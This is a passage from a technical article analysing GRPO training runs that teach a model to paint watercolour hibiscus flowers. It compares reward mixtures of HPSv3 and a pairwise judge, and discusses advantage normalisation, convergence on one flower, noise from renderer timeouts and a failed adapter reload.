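The fourth change was to stop dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four paintings score 0.74 and four score 0.68. The standard deviation is 0.03, so after division the advantages of the better and worse paintings differ by 2. If one of the worse paintings fails the gate and scores 0 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 0.24, and the difference in advantage between the better paintings and the remaining worse ones falls to about 0.25, an eighth of its earlier value. Without the division, the difference is 0.06 in both cases.

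In the geography game, the rewards in a group were nearly equal, so the same division magnified small differences. Whether the division helps depends partly on how often attempts fail outright. Paniego made all four changes together, so we can't tell from his results how much each contributed.

### Three mixtures of taste

Paniego then compared three ways of dividing the weight between the pairwise judge and HPSv3, and named the runs after the result. Each step used eight paintings:

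| Run | Judge weight | HPSv3 weight | Steps | Mean reward, first third | Mean reward, final third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hps-only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| hps-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The rewards rose in every run, but their levels can't be compared between runs because the runs weight the scores differently. The painting that scored 0.715 above would get 0.77 with the hps-led weights and 0.82 with the hps-only weights. The judge-led run made almost no progress in its first thirty steps.

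At first, the model mostly learned to avoid bad paintings, such as nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. In the first third of the hps-only run, 33 of 160 paintings scored below 0.3, compared with 11 of 160 in the last third. The median score in each group rose by 0.155, while the best score rose by only 0.034.

A rough calculation shows how much this can do to an average. If bad paintings score 0.10 and the others 0.75, replacing 22 bad ones in 160 raises the mean by about 0.09. The actual rise was 0.13, and Hugging Face attributes three-quarters of it to bad paintings becoming rare. (The model's own page, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, attributes almost none of the gain to better paintings, but the two parts it lists add up to only 0.03.)

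GRPO favours this order of learning. A blank canvas scores far below its group's average, so it gets a large negative advantage, while a good painting and a slightly better one get similar advantages. The geography model also improved quickly at first by avoiding its worst guesses.

The two runs with the pairwise judge reduced the share of bad paintings even more. In the judge-led run, it fell from about a third to about 5%. The good paintings also improved, which added 0.12 to the mean reward in the judge-led run and 0.16 in the hps-led run, compared with 0.03 in the hps-only run. The share of the canvas covered with paint rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in the judge-led run and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the hps-led run, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 in the hps-only run.

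Paniego thinks HPSv3 stopped pushing the model to do more once a painting had petals around a centre and a stem, whereas in a head-to-head comparison a good painting can still lose to a better one. But the hps-only run was shorter, and its reward was rising fastest at the end, so some of the difference may come from training time. Training time probably doesn't explain all of the difference in coverage, since coverage grew roughly twice as fast per step in the runs with the judge.

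The prompt specifies 15 to 30 filled shapes, but the model used between 7 and 9 on average. The reward didn't enforce this instruction, and the number of shapes had almost no correlation with the reward in any run (between −0.14 and +0.07), so the model gained nothing by using more shapes.

### Variations on one flower

During training, the paintings within each run grew more alike, until the median paintings from successive steps looked like versions of the same flower. The rewards within each group also became more similar. In the hps-only run, their standard deviation fell from 0.262 to 0.153.

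The narrower range of rewards is weak evidence that the paintings are alike, since two very different paintings can earn the same score. The range may have narrowed only because fewer paintings failed. With the scores assumed above, cutting the share of bad paintings from 21% to 7% would by itself lower the standard deviation from about 0.26 to 0.16. Paniego's observations of the pictures are better evidence.

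He blames the paintings' lack of variety on the pool, which contains only hibiscus flowers, and expects a more varied pool to produce more varied paintings. But he reports that the hps-only run, whose reward never used the pool, converged the most, with most of its paintings settling on the same colours. The judge-led run, which relied on the pool most, looked the most varied to him.

Something common to all three runs must therefore contribute. Each run used a single request, for a peach hibiscus, and scored each painting independently of the other seven in its group. If one composition reliably scores well, GRPO makes it more likely, and other compositions become less likely unless they score at least as well. Narreddi's first reward had no pool either, and it produced clip-art flowers that all looked the same. A more varied pool might help, but so might more varied requests or a bonus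 for differing from the rest of the group.

### Bad numbers from good paintings

Some changes in the reward had nothing to do with the paintings. In the judge-led run, the average reward fell by half a point from step 11 to step 12, although the paintings looked about as good. Step 12 had the hardest opponents of the run. The judge contributes at most 0.60 to the reward, so if it caused the entire drop, the share of comparisons won fell by more than 80 percentage points.

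This makes the average reward per step a poor measure of progress, but it harms training less because all eight paintings in a group face the same opponents. Very strong opponents can still make the comparisons useless if every painting loses to all of them. To track progress, a developer could score saved versions of the model against a fixed set of opponents.

Infrastructure failures had a more direct effect. When the renderer timed out or a scorer didn't respond, the painting got a reward of 0. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, this treated a system failure as a bad painting. Such failures affected about 1.5% of attempts across all runs and 5.2% in the worst run. If failures are independent, about 35% of groups of eight would contain at least one false zero at the 5.2% rate.

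The failures may have depended on the paintings. The server had no graphics processor and took 69 to 96 seconds to render a picture, and the limit was 90. Bleeding and texture require a lot of computation, so the most elaborate paintings may have been the most likely to miss the deadline. If so, a reward of 0 would have taught the model to use less paint.

Paniego changed the environment to return no reward in these cases and left the affected attempts out of the group. Training then neither penalises nor rewards a model for writing programs that are too slow to render.

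Another error invalidated the test after training. When Paniego reloaded the hps-only adapter, the software loaded a text-only version of the model whose layers had different names. Of the adapter's 920 parts, 700 didn't match, but the software only issued a warning and continued with the original model. The "trained" model therefore scored the same as the untrained one. Paniego discarded the results, so the figures for this run come only from paintings made during training.

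### Whose taste the judge applies

Unexpectedly, the paintings won more comparisons when the pairwise judge, which is meant to represent Paniego's taste, had less weight. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* reports that the share of comparisons won rose from 0.36 to 0.70 in the run that gave the judge a weight of 0.60. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led* reports a rise from 0.43 to 0.83 with half that weight. The hps-led run also ended with the higher HPSv3 score, 0.82 against 0.77.

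HPSv3 may have helped the model learn the basics sooner, which would fit the slow start of the judge-led run. The difference between the runs could also be due to chance, because Paniego ran each mixture only once.

Paniego himself preferred the judge-led paintings, which he found the most varied and artistically interesting. He thought the hps-led run produced convincing watercolours, but its best ones shared a soft, wet look. The judge's scores were supposed to represent his taste, but they favoured a different run from the one he preferred. However, he was considering the variety of whole runs, while the judge scored one painting at a time. He also knew which run had produced each painting.

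Paniego's ratings determine which paintings serve as opponents, and the written description sets out what to look for, but the judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, still picks the better painting. A painting can therefore win by having more of something the judge rewards, even if it looks less like the paintings Paniego loves. Paniego has also not yet tested whether the judge gives the same painting the same score twice.

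If the judge's preferences match his, it should usually prefer a painting he rated "love" to one he rated "okay", which his existing ratings would make simple to check. A blind comparison, like the one Ran and colleagues ran for SVG drawings, would test the trained models more directly. A second person could also rate the same paintings and train a second model, to test whether the method can learn a particular person's taste. Each person would then choose between unlabelled flowers from both models, and if the method works, each should prefer the flowers from their own model.
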